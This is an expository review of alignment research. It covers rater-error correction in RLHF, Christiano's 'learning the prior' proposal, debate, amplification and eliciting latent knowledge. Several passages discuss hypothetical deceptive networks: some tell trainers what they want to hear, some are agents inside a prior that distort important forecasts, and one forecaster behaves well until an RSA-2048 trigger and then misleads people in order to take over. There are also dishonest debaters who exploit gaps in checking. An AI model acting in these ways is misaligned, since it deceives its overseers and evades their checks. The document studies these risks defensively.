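### Correcting for rater error

Cases with known answers can provide that information. Suppose experts have carefully checked pairs of answers and found the two answers in each pair equally good, although one is longer. If raters choose the longer answer 73% of the time, the default in favour of length is about 1 in log-odds. On a new pair, 62% of raters prefer the longer answer, which is about 0.5 in log-odds. Subtracting the default leaves −0.5, so the majority vote for the longer answer is evidence that the shorter one is better.

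If an observer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, her behaviour can reveal more about what she wants than perfectly rational behaviour would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can go for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, but the observer can infer her preference from this only if he knows she is an optimist.

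Corrections used in practice are often much simpler. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common approach gives each annotator a separate β for reliability. Careless annotators then count for less, as in Dawid and Skene's method for the anaesthetists. But if β can't be negative, the model can't represent an annotator who is systematically wrong. It also has no term for a preference for long answers that all annotators share.

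It also treats reliability as a property of the person, and there is evidence against that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' demographics, psychological traits and behaviour predicted very little of their inconsistency in two datasets. In one of the datasets, inconsistency varied more between topics than between annotators. A correction learned on one topic may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also change a rater's judgements during a session, and proposes a way to audit data for this.

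What counts as an error is not always clear, either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who stand in for the developer's judgement, those who provide evidence about some further question, and those who have the authority to decide. A liking for long answers is an error if the question is which answer is more accurate, but it may be part of what annotators want if their preferences are supposed to decide the matter. The paper adds that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree, in which case modelling the disagreement as carelessness would mean blaming annotators for a problem with the instructions.

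### Finding out that an error model is wrong

Unchecked ratings can expose some faults. A model that gives each annotator a single reliability predicts that someone consistent about cookery will be about as consistent about politics, and researchers can test this by asking for the same judgements twice. They can also compare ratings from the start and end of a session. Even agreement between annotators would be informative, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers did not report it when describing their methods.

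A model can predict every rating and still have the values wrong, so passing these tests is not enough. The version of Shah and colleagues' program that predicted moves best also had the values wrong. Researchers need to leave some checked cases out when they fit the model, then see whether its corrected judgements are right on those cases. For the length correction, they could use pairs in which experts know that the shorter answer is better. If the model keeps recommending the longer one, it has underestimated the default, or the default is different for these questions.

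Another test is to change the conditions. If raters choose the longer answer less often when they have more time, this suggests that a default was responsible, but it assumes that extra time brings people closer to their considered judgement rather than letting them be swayed by good prose. The experts' answers can also be wrong, which Demski's 2020 proposal allows for at every level.

The checked cases also tend to be easy, because those are the ones experts can check. Someone who corrects ratings of answers that no expert can judge has to assume that raters make similar mistakes there. She can at least sort the checked cases by difficulty. If raters' preference for long answers is about the same on easy and moderately hard questions, it is more reasonable to apply the correction to the hardest ones. If the preference doubles between the two groups, she has no good estimate for the hardest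 questions, and the corrected ratings could move her beliefs in the wrong direction.

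## Christiano's 2020 procedure for learning a human prior

Correcting raters' mistakes requires cases with known answers, and those tend to be the easy ones. Christiano's *Learning the prior* starts from a similar difficulty. A developer has labelled cases, D, such as forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and new cases, D*, such as questions about the coming years that matter for planning. Nobody can check the answers to the new cases before acting on them. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and apply it to D*, so the network's inductive bias determines which lessons from the past carry over. Christiano wanted people's sense of what is plausible to determine that instead.

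### Answers that look right

A network with a poor prior needs more data than it should. In a companion post, *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argued that a poor prior is also dangerous. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), an exposition of the proposal, attributes the danger to the possibility that training could produce a network that gives answers because they look right, or one that predicts well only while this serves some other goal.

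The worry about answers that look right comes from a post Christiano wrote a month earlier, *Inaccessible Information* (2020), which describes a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail, because that helps it predict, but that doesn't mean it can answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on what they can check also reports it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a network to predict the planets' positions and check every prediction without learning anything about gravity from it.

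An engineer could try training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts by rewarding answers that are correct where people can check them and plausible where they can't. A model that honestly reports what it represents would do well, but so would one that works out which answer will satisfy the trainer. If the two models' answers agree wherever people can check, the likelihood doesn't favor either one, and the inductive bias determines which one training selects.

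Christiano suspects that satisfying the trainer is the simpler policy, because a model that already predicts people only needs to predict the trainer, while honest reporting needs extra machinery to put Alice's thoughts into words. He argues from how one might build the two policies, not from experiments. One objection is that an honest model must work out what the trainer wants to know and in what form, so it may need much of the same machinery.

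Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, as Beth Barnes, who worked on the proposal with Christiano at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose people label 1,000 answers and make ten mistakes of a predictable kind. An honest model that assigns 99% probability to the true answer each time assigns only 1% to each of the ten wrong labels. A model that predicts what the labellers will say, including their mistakes, assigns 99% to each of the 1,000 labels. The likelihood ratio favours the second model by 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, to one, so the honest model stays ahead only if the prior favours it by more than that.

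Christiano was also thinking about competition between AI systems. If inaccessible information is useful, a system that can draw on it to pursue an easily measured goal may outcompete systems that people use for goals they can't measure, such as human flourishing.

### Agents inside a broad prior

The argument about predictors with goals of their own is more speculative. It is clearest for the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program that prints a string of symbols and gives a program of n binary digits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. A forecast's loss, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, but if a rival method has a program of 100 binary digits, the prior's total loss is proven never to exceed the rival's by more than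 about 100 bits.

The guarantee doesn't determine which programs make the predictions or when the errors come. A forecast that gives the truth a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits of loss, so a limit of 100 bits allows 15 such forecasts, all of which could be about the most important questions.

The shortest program for a job may also do it in a roundabout way. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes a hypothetical version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A long program written directly in this language would be nearly ten times its normal length. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. Typing exec would take 40 characters, and the rest could be ordinary Python inside quotation marks. Nearly all the shortest programs would therefore use exec, and if the modified language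 had a security feature that Python lacks, those programs would bypass it.

Christiano thinks a reasoning agent could provide a similar shortcut. Programs picked at random are a poor guide to the world. An agent who had seen nothing of the world but had time to think could do better, for instance by ruling out worlds without observers. Suppose our observations take 10,000 binary digits to describe directly but only 9,000 using this agent's better prior, and a program for a world where such agents evolve takes 500. The description that uses the agent then takes 9,500 digits in total and gets 2⁵⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct one. Most of the prediction would therefore come from an agent with goals, who might predict accurately for years and then distort a forecast to influence an important decision.

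The guarantee is a theorem, and the exec example shows that the shortest program can produce its output indirectly. But it is a conjecture that, of the possible sources of a better prior, agents take the fewest bytes to specify. Xu's rough guess is that a simple world with agents in it might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the observations surrounding an important decision would take at least a million.

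Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns harmful need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the change follows from the agents' own reasoning and nobody has to write it into the program. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. Agents inside a program can compute only what programs can compute, so they could neither use the Solomonoff prior themselves nor simulate anyone else using it, at least in the strict sense.

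*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) is by a former sceptic who no longer finds the argument obviously flawed. The Solomonoff prior treats the predictor as standing outside the world, so it would assign low probability to the predictor running on a computer, which might lead to strange explanations. But for the prior to be malign, the agents' world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. The author guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

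Applying any of this to neural networks is a further conjecture, since SGD settles on one network of limited size and doesn't weigh every possible program. Christiano thought it unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. On AXRP, Barnes claimed only that nobody has a good reason to think a network's prior favours an honest model of the world over an agent reasoning about its training. That is enough reason to look for a better prior. Christiano planned to find one good enough that no agent inside it could gain an advantage by using a different prior.

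### Forecasts by a person, then by a network

In the simplest case, D and D* are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, so machine learning isn't needed. A person can read all the old questions with their outcomes, learn what she can from them, and forecast the new ones.

If D* is too large for that, she can forecast a random sample of it. A network then learns to imitate her forecasts and forecasts the rest. A reader pointed out under the post that this seems to let the network's strange prior back in. Christiano replied that the sample and the remaining questions come from the same distribution, where networks work well. The person has already done the difficult part, applying lessons from the past to the future. The network only has to predict how she would answer more questions of the same kind.

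This ensures good answers only on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, imagined a network that gives N answers during training and 10N afterwards, each with a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of finishing training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that other methods would have to deal with failures this rare. He argued that without his procedure, people would not even know which answers were good, so those methods would have nothing to work with.

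### The background text

Usually D is too large as well. It may contain billions of examples, while the person has time to read a few pages. Christiano's solution is to put the lessons of D into a background text, Z, which she takes as given when she makes a prediction. Z might describe some ways to extrapolate trends, state a few assumptions about the world, and estimate a wide range of quantities. The best Z is the one that maximises

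log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D with its true answer y. Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that she would give to the answer y if she believed Z. The logarithms here are natural ones.

The person only has to judge how plausible Z is and what it implies about one case at a time, and a computer adds up the results for all the cases. The sum assumes that once Z is fixed, learning the answer for one case would not change what she expects for another. The general mean M played the same role in the hierarchical model, where one group's reading affected the estimate for another only through M.

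No one could make billions of judgements for every candidate text either, so networks learn to imitate them. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, sets out the steps:

1. People read candidate texts and judge how plausible they are. Since it is hard to put an absolute probability on a text, they can compare two and say which is likelier.
2. People take a candidate text as given, look at one question, and say how probable an answer is.
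3. One network learns to imitate the judgements of plausibility, and another, which Christiano calls f, learns to imitate the predictions.
4. A program uses both networks to score candidate texts on the whole of D and searches for a better one. As the text changes, people judge the new versions and the networks keep training, so that they never have to imitate judgements about unfamiliar texts.
5. When the search has found its best text, Z*, people use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
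6. A network learns to imitate these answers and then answers the remaining questions.

The true answers in D affect only the choice of Z, and f is never fitted to them. If a person who believes Z would put the chance of rain at 70%, f should output 70%, even for a day when it rained. Ordinary training on the outcome would push the output higher, which would count as an error here.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, suspected that f would still learn facts about the data, since it would have many more adjustable parts than Z. Christiano answered that such facts would not help f predict what the person would say, which is all it is trained to do. A fact about the world can improve the score only if it is written into Z, where people can read it and judge whether it is plausible. If an engineer also trained f on the true answers, f could learn any pattern in D that the network's own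 prior favoured, and Z would no longer control the predictions.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photographs of dogs. In the labelled set D, every husky is on snow, while in the new set some are on grass. The human helpers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and they have no guidebook. A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or it might learn that a husky is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the lower half, in which case it would fail on the huskies on grass. Both rules fit D, and Barnes sees no reason to expect the network's inductive bias to favour the description of the dog.

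Here Z is a set of written instructions for labelling photographs. People who have never heard of huskies expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground beneath it. Suppose that, before seeing any photographs, they judge the rule "wolf-like dog" 1,000 times likelier than "white pixels below". The wolf rule then starts with a lead of log 1,000, or 6.9, in the objective. If people following either rule give the correct labels the same probabilities, the sums of log probabilities are equal and the lead stays at 6.9 after any number of photographs. The search therefore selects the wolf rule, and people who use it on a sample of the new photographs recognise the huskies on grass.

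But two rules rarely fit exactly equally well. It is easy to see whether the bottom of a picture is white, while whether a dog looks like a wolf is partly a matter of opinion, so people may apply the snow rule with slightly more confidence. Let the snow rule give the correct label of each image a probability of 0.95, against 0.93 for the wolf rule. Each image then reduces the wolf rule's lead by

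log(0.95 / 0.93) = 0.0213

and since 6.9 / 0.0213 is about 325, it takes about 325 images to cancel the prior. After 1,000 images the snow rule is ahead by about 1.7 million to one. A much stronger prior wouldn't help for long. If people had found the wolf rule a million times likelier instead of a thousand, it would have lost its lead after about 650 images.

A human prior therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedure finds the rule people would endorse, because in a large dataset a slight difference in fit can outweigh the prior. A single husky on grass in D would do a lot to correct the mistake. If the snow rule gives that image a probability of 0.02 and the wolf rule 0.93, it cancels the effect of about 180 of the others.

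A better text might also solve the problem. The instructions could say that huskies are wolf-like dogs, and that in this particular collection they always appear on snow. People might find this 20 times less likely than the plain wolf rule, because it claims more, but with its help they might give the correct labels a probability of 0.97. Its prior would then be 50 times that of the snow rule, and its lead would grow with every image. It would overtake the plain wolf rule after about 70 images. Someone labelling a new collection could ignore the remark about snow and still recognise a husky on grass. The same approach could work for predictable mistakes in the labels, because a text can state that labellers tend to make them. But this only works if the search finds such a text.

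Barnes points out that, in practice, anyone with this problem would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds or let them look through D and make their own notes. The procedure is for cases where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### One best text or a range of beliefs

The objective is the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the highest-scoring text is therefore the one a person would find most probable if she could update on all of D. She supplies the prior and the likelihoods, and the computer does the calculation that would take her too long.

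The most probable hypothesis is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Predictions based on it alone can be misleading. Suppose three sets of instructions have posterior probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the first implies that a certain dog is a husky while the other two imply that it isn't. Someone using only the first set would conclude that the dog is a husky, but averaging over all three gives a 60% chance that it isn't.

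People have disagreed about whether the procedure yields only a MAP estimate. On AXRP, Barnes said that the aim was to find the best distribution over hypotheses, not a single point. Christiano also wrote that Z represents a full posterior. For example, Z might include the claim that R₀, the average number of people who catch a disease from one infected person, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds the proposal ambiguous, because Christiano also describes the best Z as the set of assumptions that works best on past data, and wherever anyone has given concrete details, the result seems to be a MAP estimate.

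If Z is a distribution, then log Prior(Z) is no longer the logarithm of a probability. Christiano replaces it with a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Z departs from the prior. For a distribution q over hypotheses h, and a prior p, it is

KL = Σ q(h) × log[q(h) / p(h)]

If a person's prior for R₀ is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the penalty for a text that says "between 2 and 3" is log 10, or 2.3. The penalty for "between 2.50 and 2.51" is log 1,000, or 6.9, so that text has to fit the data better to make up for the larger penalty. If Z puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the penalty is minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability, and the objective is the MAP formula again.

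Barnes states that with this penalty, the procedure gives exactly the result of a correct Bayesian update. This holds if the program scores an uncertain text on each case by averaging, over the hypotheses in Z, the logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gives to the answer. But a person who takes an uncertain text as given would naturally combine the hypotheses into one prediction first. If the program then takes the logarithm of that prediction, the result can be quite different.

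For example, a bag of marbles is equally likely to be 90% black or 10% black, and ten draws with replacement give seven black and three white. Each black marble multiplies the odds on the mostly black bag by 9, and each white one divides them by 9. Bayes' rule therefore gives odds of 9⁴, or 6,561:1, and a probability of almost 90% that the next marble is black. Averaging the logarithms gives the same answer. If the program scores the combined predictions instead, the best Z gives the mostly black bag a probability of only about 72% and the next black marble about 67%. This method scores each marble as if it came from a freshly chosen bag, so the draws provide much less evidence about the actual bag.

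The choice between a MAP estimate and a full posterior often matters little when data are plentiful, because one hypothesis gets nearly all the probability. It still matters for unidentified quantities. If people had found the wolf rule only twice as likely as the snow rule, and both had fitted D equally well, a full posterior would leave the snow rule with a probability of one-third forever. A MAP estimate would give the labellers the wolf rule with no indication of doubt.

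### Matching ordinary training

Christiano had two main worries about the procedure. The first was that searching for a good text while training networks to interpret it might be much harder than fitting one network to D. The second was that even if the search succeeded, the forecasts might be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on D. If ordinary training gives better predictions, developers have a reason to use it instead.

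The objective favours ordinary training if people can't write a text that fits as well as a network does. On AXRP, Barnes mentioned a text that just tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. If copying gives each correct label in the husky example a probability of 0.99, against 0.93 for the best readable instructions, then over 10,000 images it scores about 625 higher on the objective, which corresponds to odds of about 10²⁷¹ to one. But anyone who copies the network is again relying on its strange prior for the new photographs. Even if people thought the readable instructions a million times likelier a priori, those instructions would have to give each correct label a probability of about 0.989 to score higher than copying.

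Barnes hoped that if a network's knowledge has some structure that people can understand, a text describing that structure will beat one that tells them to trust the network. She thought this might be achievable but was confused about how to represent knowledge in a way that allows it.

Christiano proposed going beyond human level by giving people help from AI systems. In one version, called debate, two systems argue about what to predict for a case, citing short passages from Z, and a person judges the argument. Z could then be as large as a library, because the judge would need to read only the cited passages. Christiano was excited about this approach but said that his post was not "anywhere close to a convincing argument for feasibility". The approach depends partly on whether people can reliably judge a text they will never read in full.

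## Whether people could read, score and check the background text, 2020 to 2022

Addressing one of Christiano's two worries about his procedure makes the other worse. A short text is easier to find and to judge, but it can't contain everything a network would learn from billions of examples. A longer one might match the network, but people may not be able to read it, say how plausible it is, or notice when it misleads them. Over the next two years he and other researchers looked for a form of Z that would avoid both problems.

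### From a few pages to a library

A text of a few pages has the great advantage that a person can read all of it, but searching for a good one is hard. Gradient descent improves a network by changing each weight slightly. Words can't be changed slightly, and most random changes to a paragraph turn it into nonsense. Christiano suggested that people could write candidate texts or propose changes to the current one, while a network learned to imitate their proposals. Such a network turns a list of numbers into a text, so a program could search over the numbers instead of the words. He thought it plausible that this would be easier than the usual search over networks. The network f, which predicts people's answers, would also need to learn less than it seems, because it only has to be accurate for texts close to the current one.

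A better search doesn't help with knowledge that won't fit on a few pages. In December 2021, Christiano gave Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate a certain kind of curve with books. Words can describe the curve, but the description takes up much more room than the weights and is harder to search for. He called Z a reference manual and said that in general "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text".

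His original answer was a text as long as a library, which people would consult through debates between AI systems or through amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new system to imitate the whole team, and copies of that system become the assistants for harder questions. Someone labelling a photograph might ask one assistant which breeds in the text have pointed ears and another which of those have curled tails, without reading the text herself.

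Both methods are older than Christiano's procedure, which Barnes presented as an addition to debate in a 2021 interview on AXRP. Splitting up a question only helps if people can answer the pieces. As Christiano pointed out to Filan, you can't break the question of the Eiffel Tower's height into simpler ones, because somebody has to go and look. A network may have learned the height from its training data. People who lack such facts can't judge answers that depend on them, so Z would supply the facts.

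A commenter on Christiano's post asked why the assistants couldn't consult the dataset D directly. Christiano replied that they would still have to work out what to conclude from it, at least as well as ordinary training does. A compact Z lets them do this work once. Without it, they might have to go through a billion examples for each question.

### Text on demand and annotated networks

A detailed enough background text might be many orders of magnitude larger than the network it competes with. Christiano therefore proposed that another network, a generator, should produce passages on request. Given the number i, it would output the i-th word of a text trillions of words long. He doubted that a plain sequence of words would work and preferred a tree, which divides the whole into slightly simpler parts, and those into simpler ones, until a person can read them. If every part divides into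 ten, a reader can reach any of a trillion passages in twelve steps.

With a generator, though, people see only the passages that somebody requests. Some passages might have no effect when the program scores Z on D but still affect the answers to new questions. Christiano replied that the system that judges Z's plausibility would have an incentive to find these passages, because text that doesn't affect the score on D makes Z needlessly complicated. The scheme therefore depends heavily on scoring Z well. By 2021 he had become less optimistic about compressing so much text into a network, partly because of a problem with debate called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it.

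Barnes suggested a different form, a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might say that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. People would take the notes as given, run the network on a photograph, and see which features it detected. Barnes contrasted this with giving a blind person written instructions for labelling photographs, which would have to explain how to find the edges of objects from the brightness of each pixel. An annotated network can find the edges without anyone understanding how. The search can also start from a network already fitted to D by ordinary training.

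But the notes may be wrong. If a neuron labelled "husky" responds to snow, the mislabelled network fits D as well as a correctly labelled one would, so only the human prior can expose the mistake. People would have to look at the connections and find it implausible that snow could activate a husky neuron without any contribution from ears or fur. Even correct notes may not be enough. Christiano described to Filan a network that simulates the world as atoms bouncing around. Someone with access to the simulation could locate the atoms but not the people.

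### A Z that resembles the weights

In 2021 Christiano argued that Z would probably have to look a lot like a network's weights. The weights that ordinary training finds already summarize D, and Z only has to compete with that summary. Z can therefore be about the same size as the weights, far smaller than a library of trillions of words, but to be competitive it has to hold much the same knowledge. Christiano postponed the problem of people's limited time and first considered someone who could study a Z of this size at leisure. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also thought that Z would probably end up being the weights. He said so in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), most of which he had written in January 2021.

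If they are right, the procedure resembles microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a network, study it with interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network computes), and use what they learn without deploying the network. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes saw the two ideas converging, except that Christiano's procedure searches directly for something people can understand instead of extracting it after training. One question in the exposition is whether the procedure reduces to microscope AI entirely.

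Microscope AI would still differ from Christiano's procedure in how the network is chosen. In microscope AI, the inductive bias of ordinary training determines which network people study. If training selected the snow rule for huskies, people would discover that the network used it, but they would still have to find a better rule. Christiano's procedure uses people's judgement during the search, so that judgement could favour the wolf rule from the start. This requires someone to assess how plausible an entire network and its notes are.

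### Putting a probability on the whole of Z

People may be able to use a huge Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that someone labelling a photograph needs only the few passages about dogs that look like the one pictured. But the prior probability of Z is the probability that all of it is true, so a single contradiction anywhere reduces it to zero. Even a good text can have a tiny prior probability. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% probable, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

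The search only compares candidates, so it can work with tiny numbers. The difficulty is that statements are rarely independent. In Irving's example, Z contains four versions of one statement, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf". Suppose each has a probability of 90%. Because they mean nearly the same thing, the probability that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, reduces it to 81%, because that statement is independent of the others.

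Mistaking restatements of one claim for independent claims can change which text scores highest. If Z states the husky claim in 100 different ways, the probability that they are all true is still about 90%, but someone who treats them as independent will get 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In the natural logarithms of Christiano's objective, that is an error of 10.4. The wolf rule led the snow rule by only 6.9, so a wordy statement of the wolf rule would score below a brief statement of the snow rule.

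Sorting the statements into groups first would not solve this. A network that generates sentences can usually move from one to another in small steps, so a chain of slightly different sentences connects the huskies to the tomatoes, and there is no obvious place to divide it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that produced such chains. In one of them, "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". A Z that asserted both would have a probability of zero, so the generator may need to attach probabilities to its statements, which would complicate the scoring further.

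Rohin Shah, who led the experiment with simulated demonstrators, thought debate could be used to score Z. Suppose one debater puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰, multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says 10⁻²⁴, because it puts the second half at 10⁻¹¹. They agree about the first half, so they divide the second, and keep dividing the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence, which they can debate in the ordinary way. Forty divisions are enough for a text of a trillion words.

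Irving objected that if people judge only one or two statements at the end, the method assumes that those judgements are enough to determine the probability of all of Z. Shah acknowledged that a person couldn't immediately settle the last question, how probable one sentence is given everything else in Z, because the rest of Z might contain a paraphrase that makes the sentence nearly certain or a contradiction that rules it out. He thought further debate could settle it, with the debaters quoting from the rest of Z as they would from any large source. Irving had thought about such a debate and still didn't know what it would look like, which he took as some evidence that a workable one might not exist.

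He still hoped that some version of the assumption would hold, so that the probability of Z would follow from the probabilities of small groups of n statements, which people can think through. Sometimes it does. The means of the groups in the earlier hierarchical model all followed bell curves, so their averages, variances and pairwise covariances determined everything else about them, and n = 2 was enough. But it isn't true in general. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a four-sided die, and a slight change makes it stricter. Take three statements about one roll:

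- the die shows 1 or 2;
- the die shows 1 or 3;
- the die shows 2 or 3.

For a roll of a fair four-sided die, the statements "the die shows 1 or 2", "the die shows 1 or 3" and "the die shows 2 or 3" each have a probability of 1/2, and each pair has a probability of 1/4, but all three can't be true together. If the third is replaced with "the die shows 1 or 4", these probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are true when the die shows 1, which happens a quarter of the time. A dishonest debater could therefore defend the first, impossible set by quoting correct figures for every pair.

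Shah expected a sufficiently capable system to find arguments that exploit such gaps, and suggested increasing n as systems improve. Irving thought an approximation might be good enough if people knew how it could fail and left a margin for error. He compared it to rounding in computer arithmetic, where mathematicians can prove a limit on the error for some calculations. No system, however intelligent, can find numbers that push the error past that limit. Nobody had a proof like this for statements in ordinary language, and Irving was not sure that Christiano's procedure would work.

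He did think an overall score would add something to debate. Suppose 100 rules for recognising a breed compete, and only one can be right. A debate has time for three of them, and the dishonest side claims that each is 10% probable. Those add up to 30%, which is possible. But if it gives every rule 10% over many debates, the total for all 100 is 1,000%, and only someone who looked at all the rules together would notice.

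Irving also borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. An adviser might recommend a stimulus once because supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage another time because supply doesn't. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposed letting a debater point out what the opponent would have said in reply to a different question. He acknowledged that this fails if the inconsistency is spread over too many answers to show a person.

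### Random checks

People have less to do in Christiano's last step, because they only have to answer a random sample of the new questions. He described the sample and the questions left to the network as i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that they come from the same distribution.

Hubinger doubted that this could be literally true, because training comes before use and a network might be able to tell them apart. In a standard example, a network that came across the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored, could infer that its training was over. Hubinger added that even success on i.i.d. questions depends on the network's inductive bias.

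In his view, the real gain was that people could check any answer by giving the same question to someone who has Z. If they pick the answers to check at random, the results are a fair sample of how the network behaves in use. With ordinary training, nobody can check a forecast before acting on it.

Shah thought this was the same as the i.i.d. argument. Randomly dividing the new questions into a checked group and an unchecked one makes the two groups i.i.d., regardless of where the training examples came from. Engineers already do this and call the checked group a validation set. Shah imagined a network that normally forecasts an epidemic with a formula from Z. If someone has factored RSA-2048, it instead predicts a billion cases so that everyone will stay indoors while it takes over. He asked how checking would help against such a network.

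Hubinger answered that people would check the network's predictions at random instead of trusting them because the data looked i.i.d. This makes a real difference if the checks continue while the network is in use. The epidemic forecaster would pass every check before the factoring and fail the first one after it, though that might be too late. The two largely came to agree that training questions should resemble the checked ones so that the network performs well, and that checked questions should resemble the unchecked ones so that people know how far to trust it.

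Hubinger and Shah still differed over what could count as a check. Hubinger wanted to let the network justify its answer, and to accept the answer if the justification convinced people that they would have reached it themselves. With a very large Z, this could take much less work than reaching the answer independently. Shah was surprised that Hubinger would rely on people being convinced only of what is true. Hubinger shared the concern but noted that debate relies on much the same assumption.

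### Failures too rare to find

Random checks measure average quality, so they can miss the kind of network Kokotajlo imagined, whose catastrophic answers are too rare to show up in training. If 300 checks find no bad answers, the rate of bad answers is probably below 1%, but that could still mean thousands of bad answers in a million. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo. He accepted that sampling from the real questions guarantees the right behaviour with unlimited data, but pointed out that with finite data, training can still produce a deceptive network that misbehaves a small fraction of the time.

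Christiano left such failures to other methods. The main candidate was adversarial training, in which someone looks for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains the network not to respond that way. He told Filan that the network would propose actions in a sandbox and nobody would carry them out. To make the search easier, the adversary could change the activity of the neurons directly instead of looking for an input with the same effect. It is then unclear what situation the altered neurons correspond to, and so whether the proposed action would be bad.

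Adversarial training also requires someone who can recognise bad behaviour, and Christiano claimed that his procedure contributes this ability. An adversary can collect thousands of odd photographs of dogs, but without a guide to the breeds she won't know which labels are wrong. This is a good defence of the procedure as one part of a larger scheme, but it gives no assurance about the trained network. Christiano expected that an image classifier trained in this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, images altered to fool it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Shah's point that a network with an incentive to generalise as people do might still be seeking power, and answer as people would only as a means to that. It agrees with Shah and reports finding no strong argument to the contrary.

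### Using an unsound prior to learn a sound one

A commenter called Chantiel raised a more basic objection under Christiano's post. The networks that help find Z have the same strange prior that the procedure is supposed to replace. If an agent inside that prior could manipulate the networks' predictions, it would have an incentive to manipulate the learned prior too, and to make the result look safe. The only solutions Chantiel could see were to hope that the system wasn't clever enough to do this, or to have interpretability tools good enough to detect it.

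If Z is a few pages long, the objection is weaker than it looks, because the people whose judgements of plausibility the networks imitate can read the winning text, score it themselves, and compare it with one of their own. A flawed network might make the search miss the best text, but it can't by itself make people accept a bad one. The remaining danger is a text that is persuasive but wrong. A search through millions of candidates for ones that people find plausible may well turn up some whose faults people overlook, even with no hidden agent involved. Many of these would be eliminated because they predict D poorly, but not the ones that go wrong only on new kinds of cases.

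The objection is much stronger when nobody can read all of Z. Networks then generate the passages, argue about them and help to estimate the score, so one flaw could affect both the text and every means of checking it. Similarly, if the three raters' forms all had the boxes the wrong way round, the raters' agreement with each other would not have revealed the mistake.

### Translating what a network knows

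*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Barnes as saying in 2021 that nobody had a version of the procedure that seemed likely to work, only impractical versions that pointed in the right direction. By the end of that year, Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center and was spending most of his time on a related problem. He told Filan that a network may represent the world in concepts very different from people's, and that he wanted a way to translate between them.

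The obvious method is to train a translator on examples that people have labelled, such as pictures with and without cats. But the translator may learn to report whether a person would say there is a cat, which repeats the earlier problem of answers that only look right. Christiano therefore looked for other properties that training could reward, such as translations that are simple or quick to compute. Training could also reward answers that are consistent with each other, so that a report of barking makes a report of a dog more likely, even where nobody can check either. Consistency isn't enough, because people also expect a dog when they hear barking, so a translator that predicts what people would say could pass the same test.

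He next proposed asking why the answers fit together. Training would favour a translator in which the link between barking and dogs had a simple explanation inside the network, in the extreme case a single weight, over one in which the link came from a complicated set of correlations in the input. He said none of the versions he described quite worked.

Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Like learning the prior, it aims to give people access to what a network has learned, but it doesn't require them to put a probability on all of it. It still needs something like a prior. When two translators agree on every labelled example, the choice between them depends on an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple explanations, and someone needs grounds for thinking that this bias favours the honest translator.

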